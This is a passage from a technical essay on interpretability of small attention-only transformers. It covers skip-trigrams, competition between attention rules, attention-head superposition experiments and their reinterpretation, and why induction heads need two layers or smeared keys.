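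Shlegeris gave a more realistic hypothetical example. Suppose a head attends to nouns in news articles and makes related nouns more likely. The same nouns may appear in Python code, where these predictions would be wrong. The head could avoid making them there by attending strongly to Python keywords instead and adding nothing to the logits. A list of its skip-trigrams would include the nouns but would not show that Python keywords suppress their effect.

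Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 article, replied that this behaviour is competition between skip-trigrams. Olah compared it to proteins, which can tend to bind to a given partner but be blocked by another protein that binds more strongly. Binding affinities are still a valid description, as long as anyone using them remembers this blocking. Similarly, a QK score measures how strongly a skip-trigram competes for attention. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete but hadn't realised that competition could produce this behaviour. Olah also said that the article's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" meant that the heads are independent of one another, not that the skip-trigrams within a head are.

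Both sides agree that the QK and OV tables, together with the direct path and the softmax, determine a one-layer model's output for every input (leaving position aside). We can tell without data that B blocks C in head 1, because 5 is greater than 0.

They disagree about what counts as understanding the weights. For Shlegeris, a parameter is understandable only if its role is clear without studying the other parameters or the data. The entry C … Q → T in head 1 doesn't meet that standard. It determines the answer after A and has almost no effect after B. On strings that contain neither, such as "CQ", the other head cancels it.

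Olah preferred an account that doesn't depend on the data, because the aim is to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike its training data. A full table of affinities still applies to unusual inputs, while a list of the blocking that happens in practice may fail on them. Olah added that the full table can produce the shorter list if we know which tokens occur together. Olah's account also uses data to identify skip-trigram "bugs", because the weights encode "keep … in bay" like any other rule and only knowledge of English lets us recognize it as a mistake.

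Olah is right that the tables leave nothing out, but people read only lists of the largest entries, and Shlegeris's example shows that such a list can omit the tokens that matter most. Checking for every possible blocker by hand is unrealistic, because with a vocabulary of 50,000, about 1.25 billion pairs of source tokens could compete for the attention of each destination token. Using data narrows these down to the pairs that occur together.

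How much this matters in practice depends on how often trained models rely on competition. Shlegeris expected ordinary training to find the exclusive-or solution easily but didn't report a test. Participants in a Redwood research programme had looked at language models, but Shlegeris summarised their results only by saying that bigrams and skip-trigrams describe such a model "somewhat but not excellently".

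Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give more detailed evidence from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a small number of active features, and looked for the pairs of source and destination tokens that activate each feature in a head's output. In the first layer, where heads read the token embeddings directly, one feature responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, but stays off if "twitter" also appears. The word "twitter" plays the same part as B in head 1, because it has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) but contributes almost nothing to the feature (−0.007 against 0.119).

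Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and the blocking token a distractor. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a feature's source and destination tokens also contained its distractor, and the feature was weaker in those examples on average. When they inserted the distractor at the start of texts that had activated the feature, the activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy. This is good evidence that the distractor weakens the feature.

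It is less clear how common absence rules are. The paper says that over a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor in one place and over a third in another. Its criterion is also loose, because it counts any token that has a negative contribution, however small, and a higher attention score than the feature's main source. Even so, the paper found that about 100 skip-trigram-like rules describe most features well, though less accurately in later layers. The test probably overstates how well the rules work, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it at all, leaving out most of the difficult cases in between.

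### What else one layer may do

Neel Nanda, another author of the 2021 article, agreed that one-layer models don't just implement skip-trigrams, and listed other things they probably do. He presented the list as a quick brainstorm, and most of its items are guesses about mechanisms that a model could easily learn.

Two of them rely on competition. One is a hierarchy, in which one skip-trigram stops another from applying, as in Shlegeris's example. The other concerns repeated source tokens. Suppose a head normally attends to a marker at the start of the text, where it does nothing, and only A can draw its attention away. If A scores 10 and the marker 0, a single A gets more than 99.99% of the attention, so further copies make almost no difference. If A scores 0 and the marker 5, one A gets 0.67% of the attention, two get 1.33% and three get 1.98%, so the head roughly counts them. The same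 two tables can therefore describe a head that detects a token or one that counts it, depending on the size of the scores. Friedman and colleagues found what looks like counting in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where one feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

Nanda also expected attention to decrease with distance. A "keep" three paragraphs earlier is little help in predicting the word after "in", so a head could lower a source token's score more the further back it is. The starting marker would also help, by giving the head somewhere to attend when no rule applies. Otherwise the head would spread its attention over nearby tokens that are irrelevant to the prediction.

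A layer might also detect the type of text in its context. Words such as "yield" and "return" are much more common in Python than in prose, and a head could attend to them from any position and make all typical Python tokens more likely. Nanda acknowledged that this is in some sense still a collection of skip-trigrams, but the adjustment is the same for every current token and would probably level off once enough of these words had appeared.

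The last item is a rule that uses the previous token and largely ignores the current one. If the tokenizer splits "can't" and "don't" so that both end in the same token, a model needs the token before it to distinguish the two words. Such a rule fits the skip-trigram format, with nearly the same entries for every destination token. Rules that depend on distance also fit if skip-trigrams may specify positions. These items therefore add to the list of rules, but the model can still be described as a sum of them.

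### A symbolic indirect-object task

Shlegeris built the exclusive-or model by hand. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, cited Shlegeris's argument as a starting point and trained small models on a related problem. The task is a stripped-down version of indirect object identification. Each input has a start marker, three names and a separator. The first two names differ, the third repeats one of them, and the model must predict the other. The answer is "John" after "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" after "John Mary John".

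The six names and the two markers make a vocabulary of eight tokens. Each of the 30 ordered pairs of names has two possible third names, which makes 60 sequences. The models had no feed-forward layers or layer normalization. Their residual stream had eight dimensions, shared equally among the heads, so adding a head didn't add parameters. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, and the loss covered only the final prediction.

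| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| No attention layer | 1/6 probability for each name |
| One layer, one head | About 50% probability for each of the two names in the input |
| One layer, two heads | 100% accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no positional embeddings | About 70% accuracy |

Adhikari suggests that a single head can't both identify the right name and copy it. For a head that treats all names alike, a short proof is possible. Let w(John, 1) be the exponential of the score that the separator gives to "John" in first place, and so on. If the head copies the names it attends to, then "John Mary Mary" requires

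w(John, 1) > w(Mary, 2) + w(Mary, 3)

and "John Mary John" requires

w(Mary, 2) > w(John, 1) + w(John, 3)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives 0 > w(Mary, 3) + w(John, 3), which is impossible because exponentials are positive. If the head instead lowers the logits of the names it attends to, names that don't appear in the input get the highest logits.

The perfect score with two heads shows that the model can fit the task, but it doesn't measure generalization because no sequences were held out. It also doesn't show that the task requires more than skip-trigrams. Adhikari describes the problem as beyond bigram and skip-gram models, but this is true only if the rules ignore position. One head can always attend to the first two names and add 4 to the logit of each, while the other always attends to the third name and subtracts 8. The correct name then ends up at +4, the repeated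 name at −4 and all others at 0. Both attention patterns are fixed, so this is a plain sum of skip-trigrams in Shlegeris's sense and involves no competition.

The trained model partly resembles this scheme. Its first head attends to the first two names and copies them. When Adhikari gave all names the same embedding, so that only position could guide attention, the second head attended mainly to the third name. The first head's output pointed roughly towards the sum of the two names, and the second head's towards the correct name minus the repeated one.

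With normal embeddings, the second head also appeared to attend to whichever of the first two names was not repeated. It can't be choosing that name by checking the third, because in a one-layer model the separator's scores for the first two names depend only on those names and their positions. The ratio between their attention weights is therefore the same whichever name comes third. But the pattern can arise in an average over many pairs of names if the head scores some names higher than others. A high-scoring name takes most of the attention if it appears once, but splits that attention between two places if it appears twice, so among the first two names, the unrepeated one gets more attention on average.

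Something similar must explain the 70% accuracy without positional embeddings. The correct name appears once, the repeated name twice and the others not at all. If the model treated all names alike, it would favour either the repeated name or the absent ones. To do better, its heads have to treat some names differently.

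## What do models learn when several skip-trigrams conflict?

Rules such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are called OV-incoherent because they conflict when one head has to store both. In May 2023, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan of Anthropic trained one-layer models on more of these rules than the models had heads. The models spread the rules over several heads, and the researchers concluded that heads can store rules in superposition. In July, the team worked out how a simpler model does the task and found that two heads are enough for a large number of such rules. The team then lost confidence in its earlier conclusion.

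### Why one head is not enough

In the rules 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, the digits are arbitrary tokens. If a 0 came earlier, the model should predict 4 after a 1 and 5 after a 2. Without an earlier 0, every token is equally likely.

Let d_b(c) be the amount that the direct path adds to the logit of token c when the current token is b. If the context contains no 0, the head has to level out the logits, so its own contribution must be k − d_b(c) for some constant k. Now insert a 0 that draws a share w of the attention. The head's previous contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, and the 0 adds its row of the OV table in proportion to w:

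logit(c) = d_b(c) + (1 − w)(k − d_b(c)) + w OV(0, c)

This simplifies to

logit(c) = w [d_b(c) + OV(0, c)] + (1 − w) k

The last term is the same for every c, so it doesn't affect the prediction.

Anthropic's models had trivial unembeddings as well as trivial embeddings. On the direct path, each token then affects only its own logit, so neither 1 nor 2 favours 4 over 5. The logit of 4 exceeds the logit of 5 by w [OV(0, 4) − OV(0, 5)], which has the same sign after a 1 as after a 2, so the model ranks 4 and 5 in the same order in both cases. One of the two rules must therefore fail, meaning that its out token gets a probability of at most 50%.

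Jermyn, Olah and Henighan attributed the failure to the OV circuit having no information about which token is attending. But the formula shows that the failure also depends on the direct path being fixed. With learned embeddings, the direct path could raise the logit of token 4 by 5 after a 1, and the logit of token 5 by the same amount after a 2. The head could attend to the current token and cancel these increases, unless a 0 drew its attention away. A single head with a large enough dimension could then handle any number of rules that begin with 0.

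### The superposition reading

The idea that heads might store rules in superposition came from Anthropic's earlier work on neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that simple networks could represent more features than they had neurons if each feature was rarely active. The features interfered with one another slightly, but rarely enough that the network still benefited overall. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan similarly expected attention layers to represent more skip-trigrams than they had heads. They thought that attention layers also learn more general rules, but that skip-trigrams were enough for a demonstration.

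To see how a trained model had stored its rules, they drew a diagram for each head. Lines connected destination tokens to the source tokens they attended to, with thicker lines for stronger attention, and colours showed which logits the head raised or lowered. When the data contained more incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, each rule no longer had its own head, and in the published example every rule involved at least two. They warned that anyone studying one of these heads alone could easily misunderstand it. With many rules the diagrams became too complex to read, although the team saw hints of a regular geometry. The note gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the models had learned the rules.

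Superposition of this kind is possible. In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Mathwin and colleagues set the weights of a two-head model by hand so that it stores three conflicting rules. The version below uses illustrative numbers and adds the rule 0 … 3 → 6. In head A, the OV row for 0 adds 10 to the logit of token 4, subtracts 10 from that of token 5 and adds 6 to that of token 6. Head B does the same with tokens 4 and 5 swapped. A head that doesn't attend to 0 attends to a start marker and adds nothing to the logits.

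| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| 2 | B | −10 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | 0 | 12 |

With a vocabulary of seven tokens, the right answer gets a probability of at least 98% in each row. No head is dedicated to the rule for 3, and if either head is missing, the model predicts 4 or 5 instead. Two heads allow three such combinations and three heads allow seven, so the number of rules can grow faster than the number of heads. The drawback is interference, which appears as a logit of 6 for token 6 when that token is the wrong answer.

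### Two heads that cancel

Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported in Anthropic's July 2023 notes that they hadn't understood the algorithm behind the May result. They had since studied a simpler model with two heads, which stores the rules differently from the hand-built model above.

Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts the out token of whatever rule that token belongs to, as if the token 0 had already appeared. After a 1 it raises the logit of 4, and after a 2 it raises the logit of 5. The other head attends to the token 0 if there is one and adds nothing to the logits. If there is no token 0, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head 0 added.

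Suppose the predicting head adds 5 and the vocabulary has 12 tokens. The logits of the other 11 tokens stay at zero.

| Context | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Logit of the out token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 came earlier | +5 | 0 | 5 | 93.1% |
| No earlier 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 | 8.3% |

The first probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 11) = 148.4 / 159.4. The second is 1/12, the same as for every other token.

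The attention doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the current token scores 8 in both heads and every other token scores 0, except that the token 0 scores 16 in the cancelling head. In a 20-token context without the token 0, each head gives 99.4% of its attention to the current token. The two heads have identical attention weights, so their outputs still cancel exactly. If one of the earlier tokens is a 0, the cancelling head gives it more than 99.9% of its attention, while the predicting head still adds 4.97.

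Conerly, Jermyn and Olah say that two heads can model a large number of these rules with zero loss. This can only apply to tokens that a rule determines, because the others are random. Even for those tokens, the loss only approaches zero. It is 0.07 nats when the predicting head adds 5 and 0.0005 nats when it adds 10.

Adding another rule that begins with 0 requires one more row in each head's OV table, with +5 in the predicting head and −5 in the cancelling head. The new rows don't affect the other rules. The head dimension limits how many rules can be stored exactly, since n rules need n independent rows.

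Anthropic's rules all began with the same token, so a single cancelling head was enough. A harder version would combine K source tokens with n destination tokens and give each of the K × n pairs its own out token. The predicting head could raise all K candidates for the current token, but eliminating those whose source was missing would take K cancelling heads. Alternatively, each destination token could have its own head, which would take n heads, or ten for 100 rules in a 10-by-10 grid. A model with fewer heads would need a more compact scheme, and superposition would be a much more natural candidate than in Anthropic's task.

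The cancelling algorithm relies on competition for attention, like the solution to the exclusive-or problem. Searching for large OV entries would again miss the most important token, the 0, because its row is empty in both heads even though it determines whether any rule applies.

### What trained models did instead

Conerly, Jermyn and Olah found that in trained models, the two heads each handle some of the skip-trigrams, rather than one head always predicting and the other always cancelling.

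They did not explain how this works, but the algorithm allows a simple explanation. Attention scores depend on the destination token, so the heads can switch roles from rule to rule. After a 1, the first head can predict while the second cancels, and after a 2 they can swap. The output is the same either way. Five rules allow 2⁵ = 32 such arrangements, and one head does all the predicting in only two of them. The loss doesn't favour those two, so we should expect random initial weights to lead to a mixed arrangement, which would look tangled to someone looking for one rule per head.

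After working out the algorithm, the team wrote that "we no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. This was only a partial retreat, because they had explained a simpler two-head model, and the July note doesn't return to the larger models or diagrams from May. Those models might have used a version of the cancelling algorithm spread over more heads, the combinations in the hand-built example, or something else.

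Mathwin and colleagues provide some independent evidence from a project on separating rules that share heads. They reproduced Anthropic's dataset with 100,000 prompts of 11 tokens each and trained a one-layer model with four heads on five rules, from 0 … 1 → 6 to 0 … 5 → 10. When they removed heads in every combination, the model still followed four of the rules as long as one particular head remained, but the rule for 4 needed all four heads.

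Their test counts a rule as belonging to a head if the right token still has the highest logit after the other heads are removed. A predicting head would pass for every rule it predicts, because the cancelling head adds nothing when a 0 is present. The test would therefore overlook the cancelling head, even though the model would make false predictions without it whenever the 0 was missing. So the four rules that each seem to belong to a single head are consistent with the cancelling algorithm, but the fifth is harder to explain that way.

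Heads in the hand-built model attend fully to the 0, but Mathwin and colleagues noticed in their replication that the heads of their trained models don't appear to. That fits a predicting head, which attends to the current token, but they didn't investigate the mechanism further. The OV tables should show which mechanism the trained models use. The large entries would be in the row for 0 if the heads use combinations, and in the rows for the destination tokens, with opposite signs in different heads, if they cancel.

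### A task with two source tokens

In August 2023, Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe looked for superposition in a task where the destination token never changes. They called the task OV-coherent because it has no conflict between destination tokens. Instead, how a head should treat one source token depends on another source token, which the head may not be attending to.

The inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. Some are pure noise, with the context and the next token drawn from 5 to 11. The others end in 0 and contain exactly two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which may be the same. Each unordered pair of signal tokens has its own completion. There are ten pairs:

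| Pair | 1,1 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 1,4 | 2,2 | 2,3 | 2,4 | 3,3 | 3,4 | 4,4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

After "7 4 10 3 0", for example, the model should predict 8, because the context contains a 3 and a 4.

Greenspan and Wynroe trained a one-layer attention-only model with two heads of dimension 5, and it solved the task with perfect accuracy. Each head learned a ranking of the signal tokens and put nearly all its attention on the highest-ranked one in the context. Head A ranked them 2, 3, 4, 1, and head B ranked them in the reverse order, 1, 4, 3, 2. Because the rankings are reversed, each head always attends to a different token when a context contains two different signal tokens.

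The rankings also tell a head something about tokens it isn't attending to. If head A attends to a 3, there can't be a 2 in the context, since the 2 would have drawn its attention. Head A can therefore support the completions for 1,3 and 3,3 and 3,4, and leave out the one for 2,3. The same reasoning gives every entry in this idealized table:

| Attended token | Pairs that head A supports | Pairs that head B supports |
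|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,1 | 1,1; 1,2; 1,3; 1,4 |
| 2 | 1,2; 2,2; 2,3; 2,4 | 2,2 |
| 3 | 1,3; 3,3; 3,4 | 2,3; 3,3 |
| 4 | 1,4; 4,4 | 2,4; 3,4; 4,4 |

In "7 4 10 3 0", head A attends to the 3 and head B to the 4. Only the pair 3,4 has the support of both heads. If each head adds 5 to the logit of every completion it supports, 8 has a logit of 10, four other completions have 5, and the remaining seven tokens have 0. The model then gives the correct answer, 8, a probability of 97.3%.

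Here the heads would have succeeded without eliminating anything, because 3,4 is the only pair that contains both a 3 and a 4. Elimination matters when a signal token appears twice. With two 3s in the context, both heads attend to a 3. Head A rules out a 2, and head B rules out a 1 and a 4, so 3,3 is the only pair that both heads support, and its completion gets 98.0%. If each head instead supported all four pairs containing a 3, those pairs would tie at 25%.

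The trained model was less tidy than the table, especially in head A. Greenspan and Wynroe found reversed rankings in most of their runs. A few models with head dimensions below 3 split their attention among signal tokens instead, and the researchers found these much harder to interpret. Even a head dimension of 1 was enough for perfect accuracy on sequences with a signal.

### One head can do it too

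Greenspan and Wynroe were also surprised that one head could solve the task if its dimension was at least 4. Lawrence Chan explained how in a forum comment on their work.

The head attends equally to the two signal tokens and to nothing else. In its OV table, each signal token's row gives a logit of 30 to the completion for two copies of that token and 20 to the completion for each pair that combines it with a different signal token. (Chan's table has the same proportions with smaller numbers.) After a 3 and a 4, the head averages the two rows. The completion for 3,4 gets 20, those for 3,3 and 4,4 get 15, and no other gets more than 10, so the right answer has a probability of 98.7%. After two 3s, the completion for 3,3 gets 30 and the next highest get 20.

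Every signal sequence contains exactly two signal tokens, so the attention weights never change. The solution is therefore a sum of skip-trigrams, with no competition between the signal tokens. Greenspan and Wynroe had designed the task to require a nonlinear function of several source tokens, but it doesn't, unlike the exclusive-or problem, which no such sum can solve.

The OV table in Chan's solution has four independent rows, one for each signal token, which explains why dimension 4 is enough. Chan thought that a smaller dimension couldn't come close, because the head wouldn't be able to tell the four tokens apart. But the completions can be separated with less. Give the signal tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 the code numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6. The ten possible sums of two code numbers are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12, all of them different, so the sum s identifies the pair. Let σ be the sum that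 belongs to a given completion, and set that completion's logit to

10 s σ − 5 σ² = 5 s² − 5 (s − σ)²

The logit is highest when σ = s, and the correct completion's logit exceeds all others by at least 5. This requires only two patterns in the OV table, one proportional to σ and one to σ². A single head of dimension 2 can hold both, or two heads of dimension 1 can hold one each. Either way, the heads attend equally to the two signal tokens, as before. Dimension 4, where the one-head models succeeded in training, is therefore not a mathematical minimum.

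### Was it superposition?

Chan objected more broadly to both experiments, arguing that Anthropic's team had mistaken an unfamiliar algorithm for a model storing more rules than it has room for. In Chan's view, they had wrongly assumed that skip-trigrams were the natural units of the task. The task can instead be described in two parts, predicting from the current token and cancelling that prediction if the 0 is missing, which two heads perform. Chan credited the team with pointing out the mistake themselves.

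The disagreement depends on how superposition is defined. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron or head seems to do several unrelated things, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap a little. Some change of coordinates will separate the features if there are fewer of them than dimensions, but not if there are more.

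Chan's example of the difference is a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and gives some neurons the job of computing the first square and others the second. Someone who tests the neurons with x and y separately will find that they respond to both, and might suspect superposition. But the problem has only two dimensions, and the neurons are tidy when described in terms of x + y and x − y. The cancelling heads are a close parallel, because they look mixed only in a description that lists one skip-trigram at a time.

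For Anthropic's task, the objection is convincing for the July model. That model has a two-part algorithm, two heads and no interference between rules, so superposition isn't needed to explain it. But the hand-built model of Mathwin and colleagues shows that a two-head network could also store conflicting rules as overlapping combinations. We can't infer from the existence of a simpler algorithm which one the larger models from May had learned.

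A commenter on Shlegeris's post, *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, went further and took both toy results as clear demonstrations that sets of skip-trigrams are a poor model of trained transformers. This is true of the individual heads in both experiments, but a table of skip-trigrams does correctly describe the predictions of Anthropic's model as a whole. Its two heads together raise the logit of 4 when a 0 is followed later by a 1, which is the skip-trigram that the researchers planted.

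Chan's case against the OV-coherent result is also strong. The model had two heads of dimension 5, which gave it ten dimensions for four signal tokens, so a lack of dimensions did not force tokens or rules to overlap. A single head would have been enough. One of the two original researchers later agreed that they had used the concept loosely and said the work seemed less impressive in retrospect.

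Chan's explanation of why the model used both heads is weaker. Chan suggested that the heads' limited dimension was part of the reason, since it restricts the rank of each OV table. But a table with four signal rows has rank at most 4, so a head of dimension 5 can hold the whole solution. The researcher who replied confirmed that two-head models still learned reversed rankings when the simpler method was available. Training seems to favour elimination over averaging, but nobody in the exchange identified why.

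In the same reply, the researcher called models with two heads of dimension 1 the more interesting case. Those models do have fewer dimensions than signal tokens, and the researcher believed they needed the ranking of tokens to succeed. The code numbers above show that they don't, since both heads can attend equally to the signal tokens. That solution also wouldn't count as superposition in Chan's sense, because it distinguishes tokens by their position along one line instead of giving each its own direction.

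Anthropic described a similar trick in January 2024 under the name "magnitude-based representation". Suppose three tokens have logits x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, where x is a neuron's value. A different token has the highest logit when x is 1, 2 or 3. The team had seen this in a one-layer language model trained so that few neurons were active at once. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", and the model used the difference to predict suitable next tokens. Greenspan and Wynroe's smallest models may have done something comparable with their split attention, but no one has worked out their algorithm.

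### How to detect a real shortage

If superposition is a response to a lack of heads, it should disappear when a model has enough of them. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports a pattern like this in one-layer models that learn several regression tasks (estimating a numerical relationship from examples in the context). With two tasks and four heads, each task had its own pair of heads. With three heads, one head worked on both tasks, with positive weights for one and negative weights for the other. Each task naturally uses a pair of heads, so the threshold for two tasks was four heads instead of the two we would expect from counting one head per task.

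With the cancelling algorithm, the threshold in Anthropic's task is two heads, no matter how many rules begin with the same token. The May conclusion relied on comparing the number of rules with the number of heads, which gave the wrong threshold.

A similar correction took place in research on neurons. One toy model appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and did better than a model that computed 50 of them and ignored the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to the training data, where a side effect of the design had mixed the inputs into the target outputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. The mistake here came from the data rather than the choice of units, but in both cases superposition had seemed necessary to explain why a model performed better than a simple count allowed.

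Skip-trigrams can also produce a more plausible shortage of dimensions. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a two-layer model whose second layer copies labels using skip-trigrams. The model has eight heads of dimension 8 to handle 12,800 classes, though it only has to compare two classes in any one sequence. One would expect superposition when there are many rarely used patterns and few dimensions. The heads' average attention to the correct token levelled off at around 0.8, which the paper suggests may be a sign that they rely on one another to correct their errors. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and there is reason for caution because heads also complemented each other in the OV-coherent task, where one head would have been enough.

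The superposition hypothesis still has support, even without its first example. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) supports it with a different toy model, in which five attention rules share two heads, and with language model features to which several heads contribute. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested an 18-layer language model by building two simplified replacements for its attention. In one, a feature could draw on several heads, while the other tied each feature to a single head. For the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, which they called a moderate update in favour of superposition. This is good evidence that attention features extend over several heads, but every rule in the cancelling model also extended over more than one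 head, even though that task required only two heads in total.

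## What does a repeated subsequence require that a skip-trigram does not?

A skip-trigram rule such as 0 … 1 → 4 holds in every sequence, so a model can store it in its weights. In a repeated subsequence, the pairings change between sequences. "c" may follow "q" in one sequence, and "m" may follow it in the next, so the model has to read each pairing from the current sequence. Its weights can store only a general method for finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting the token that came after it.

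### Why the tokens should be random

In ordinary text, a stored rule and a lookup of earlier text often lead to the same prediction. For example, one common tokenizer splits "Dursley" so that the last two pieces are "urs" and "ley". When a model predicts "ley" after the second "urs" in a story, it may have looked up what followed the first "urs". But it may also have stored the skip-trigram ley … urs → ley, because the two pieces go together in any text about the Dursleys.

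*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A stored list of likely pairs doesn't help on such a sequence, and neither does picking out earlier tokens that usually fit.

A head can still lower the loss by copying blindly, which means making every earlier token more likely. Suppose a run contains 25 different tokens from a vocabulary of 64, and a copy of the run has begun. Blind copying narrows the next token to 25 candidates, which lowers the loss from ln 64 = 4.16 to ln 25 = 3.22 nats. An induction head can bring the loss close to zero.

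### The two-layer circuit

Take the sequence "k q c m q", which should continue with "c". A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes the token it finds there into the current position. This is the previous-token head. A head in the second layer, the induction head, then compares the current token with these predecessors. Suppose that a match scores 8 and everything else scores 0:

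| Position | Token | Predecessor written in by the first layer | Match with the current "q" | Attention from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | none | no | 0.03% |
| 2 | q | k | no | 0.03% |
| 3 | c | q | yes | 99.87% |
| 4 | m | c | no | 0.03% |
| 5 | q | m | no | 0.03% |

The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to. If full attention to a token adds 8 to that token's logit, "c" gets a probability of 97.9% with a vocabulary of 64 tokens.

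The algebra from the one-layer case needs one change. After the first layer, the vector at position j holds a trace of the previous token as well as the token itself:

x_j = W_E t_j + W_OV^prev W_E t_(j−1)

where "prev" marks the previous-token head. Put this into the key side of the score formula, and the score from position i to position j gains the term

t_i · (W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_OV^prev W_E) t_(j−1)

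leaving out the division by √d. The product in brackets is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible predecessor of the source. Researchers call this K-composition, because the first head's output reaches the second through its keys. For induction, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. The OV table needs a strong diagonal too. The circuit then works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

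The previous-token head also has to write into its own part of the residual stream. Otherwise the induction head couldn't distinguish a position that holds "q" from one that follows "q", and would attend to the first "q" as much as to "c".

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends there. In the example, the earlier head would retrieve position 2 and the induction head would attend to position 3. This method works only in models that add position to the residual stream.

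### Why one layer is not enough

In a single layer, an attention score depends on the source token and the destination token. An induction head's score must depend on the token before the source, but no earlier head has written that token into the source position. The four sequences below show the problem, and each contains the same five tokens and ends in "q".

| | "c" in second place | "m" in second place |
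|---|---|---|
| "q" in first place | q c k m q → c | q m k c q → m |
| "k" in first place | k c q m q → m | k m q c q → c |

A one-layer model that ignores position makes the same prediction for all four. Position helps, but it turns the task into the exclusive-or problem from Shlegeris's counterexample, where the answer depends on whether two conditions agree. The same proof shows that no sum of skip-trigrams gets all four right, even if the skip-trigrams specify positions, and no single head does either. Two heads can do it by making tokens compete for attention.

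So one layer can manage a short list of sequences if it has enough heads. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that the cost grows with length. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is none. Let h be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision. A one-layer model that solves the task for every sequence of length n must have

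h m p ≥ c n

for some constant c > 0. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a number of bits proportional to log n.

The proof turns the model into a message between two players. Alice holds k bits, and Bob holds a number i between 1 and k. Alice may send Bob one message, after which Bob must name the i-th bit. Alice doesn't know i, so in the worst case her message needs at least k bits. Now let them build a sequence together. Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts a "?" just before the i-th bit and a 0 before each of the others, and a final "?" ends the sequence. If Alice holds 1, 0, 1 and Bob holds 2, they get

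0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token that followed the earlier "?" is a 0, which is Alice's second bit. A model that solves the induction task therefore solves the game.

In a one-layer model, Alice can send a short message that lets Bob finish the computation. At the last position, each head's output is a weighted average with one term per token, and each term depends only on that token and its position. Alice adds up the terms for her tokens, and Bob adds up the rest. For each head, Alice sends her weighted average (m numbers) and the logarithm of its total weight (one number). The message is at most a constant times h m p bits, but it must contain at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, which gives the bound.

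The proof holds for any embedding, any positional encoding and any function after the attention layer, including a feed-forward layer. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), similar arguments show that a one-layer model of fixed size can't recognise correctly nested brackets in sequences of every length.

But the theorem doesn't explain why ordinary one-layer language models lack induction heads. For a model with 12 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers, the product is 12,288 even if we count only the 64 numbers that each head passes on, while the models of Elhage and colleagues read just 2,048 tokens. A bound of this kind doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that length. Such a solution may be hard to find in training, though. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Bietti and colleagues trained two-layer models on an induction task but had difficulty with one-layer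 models.

### Smeared keys

If the missing ingredient is the previous token, a model that receives it for free should need only one layer. Olsson and colleagues tested this by mixing each key with the one before it:

k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learns a number α, which σ maps to a weight between 0 and 1. The weight sets how much of each position's key comes from its own token and how much from the previous token. This mix is called a smeared key. When σ(α) is near 0, the position of "c" in "k q c m q" carries the key of "q", so the final "q" attends to "c". The values are not smeared, so the head copies "c". At σ(α) = 0.5, the head would attend to the first "q" as strongly as to "c".

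This small change also breaks the proof above. The key for each of Alice's bits now depends on the token before it, which Bob chose, so Alice can't add up her terms on her own.

Olsson and colleagues confirmed this prediction by measuring how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which indicates how well the model uses context. Ordinary one-layer models never developed much of an advantage at the later token, but one-layer models with smeared keys did. Deeper models developed it earlier in training when they had smeared keys. This is stronger evidence than the absence of induction heads in one-layer models, since one- and two-layer models differ in many other ways. It shows that access to the previous token is enough to produce the improvement in a small model. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models.

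### Scoring a head

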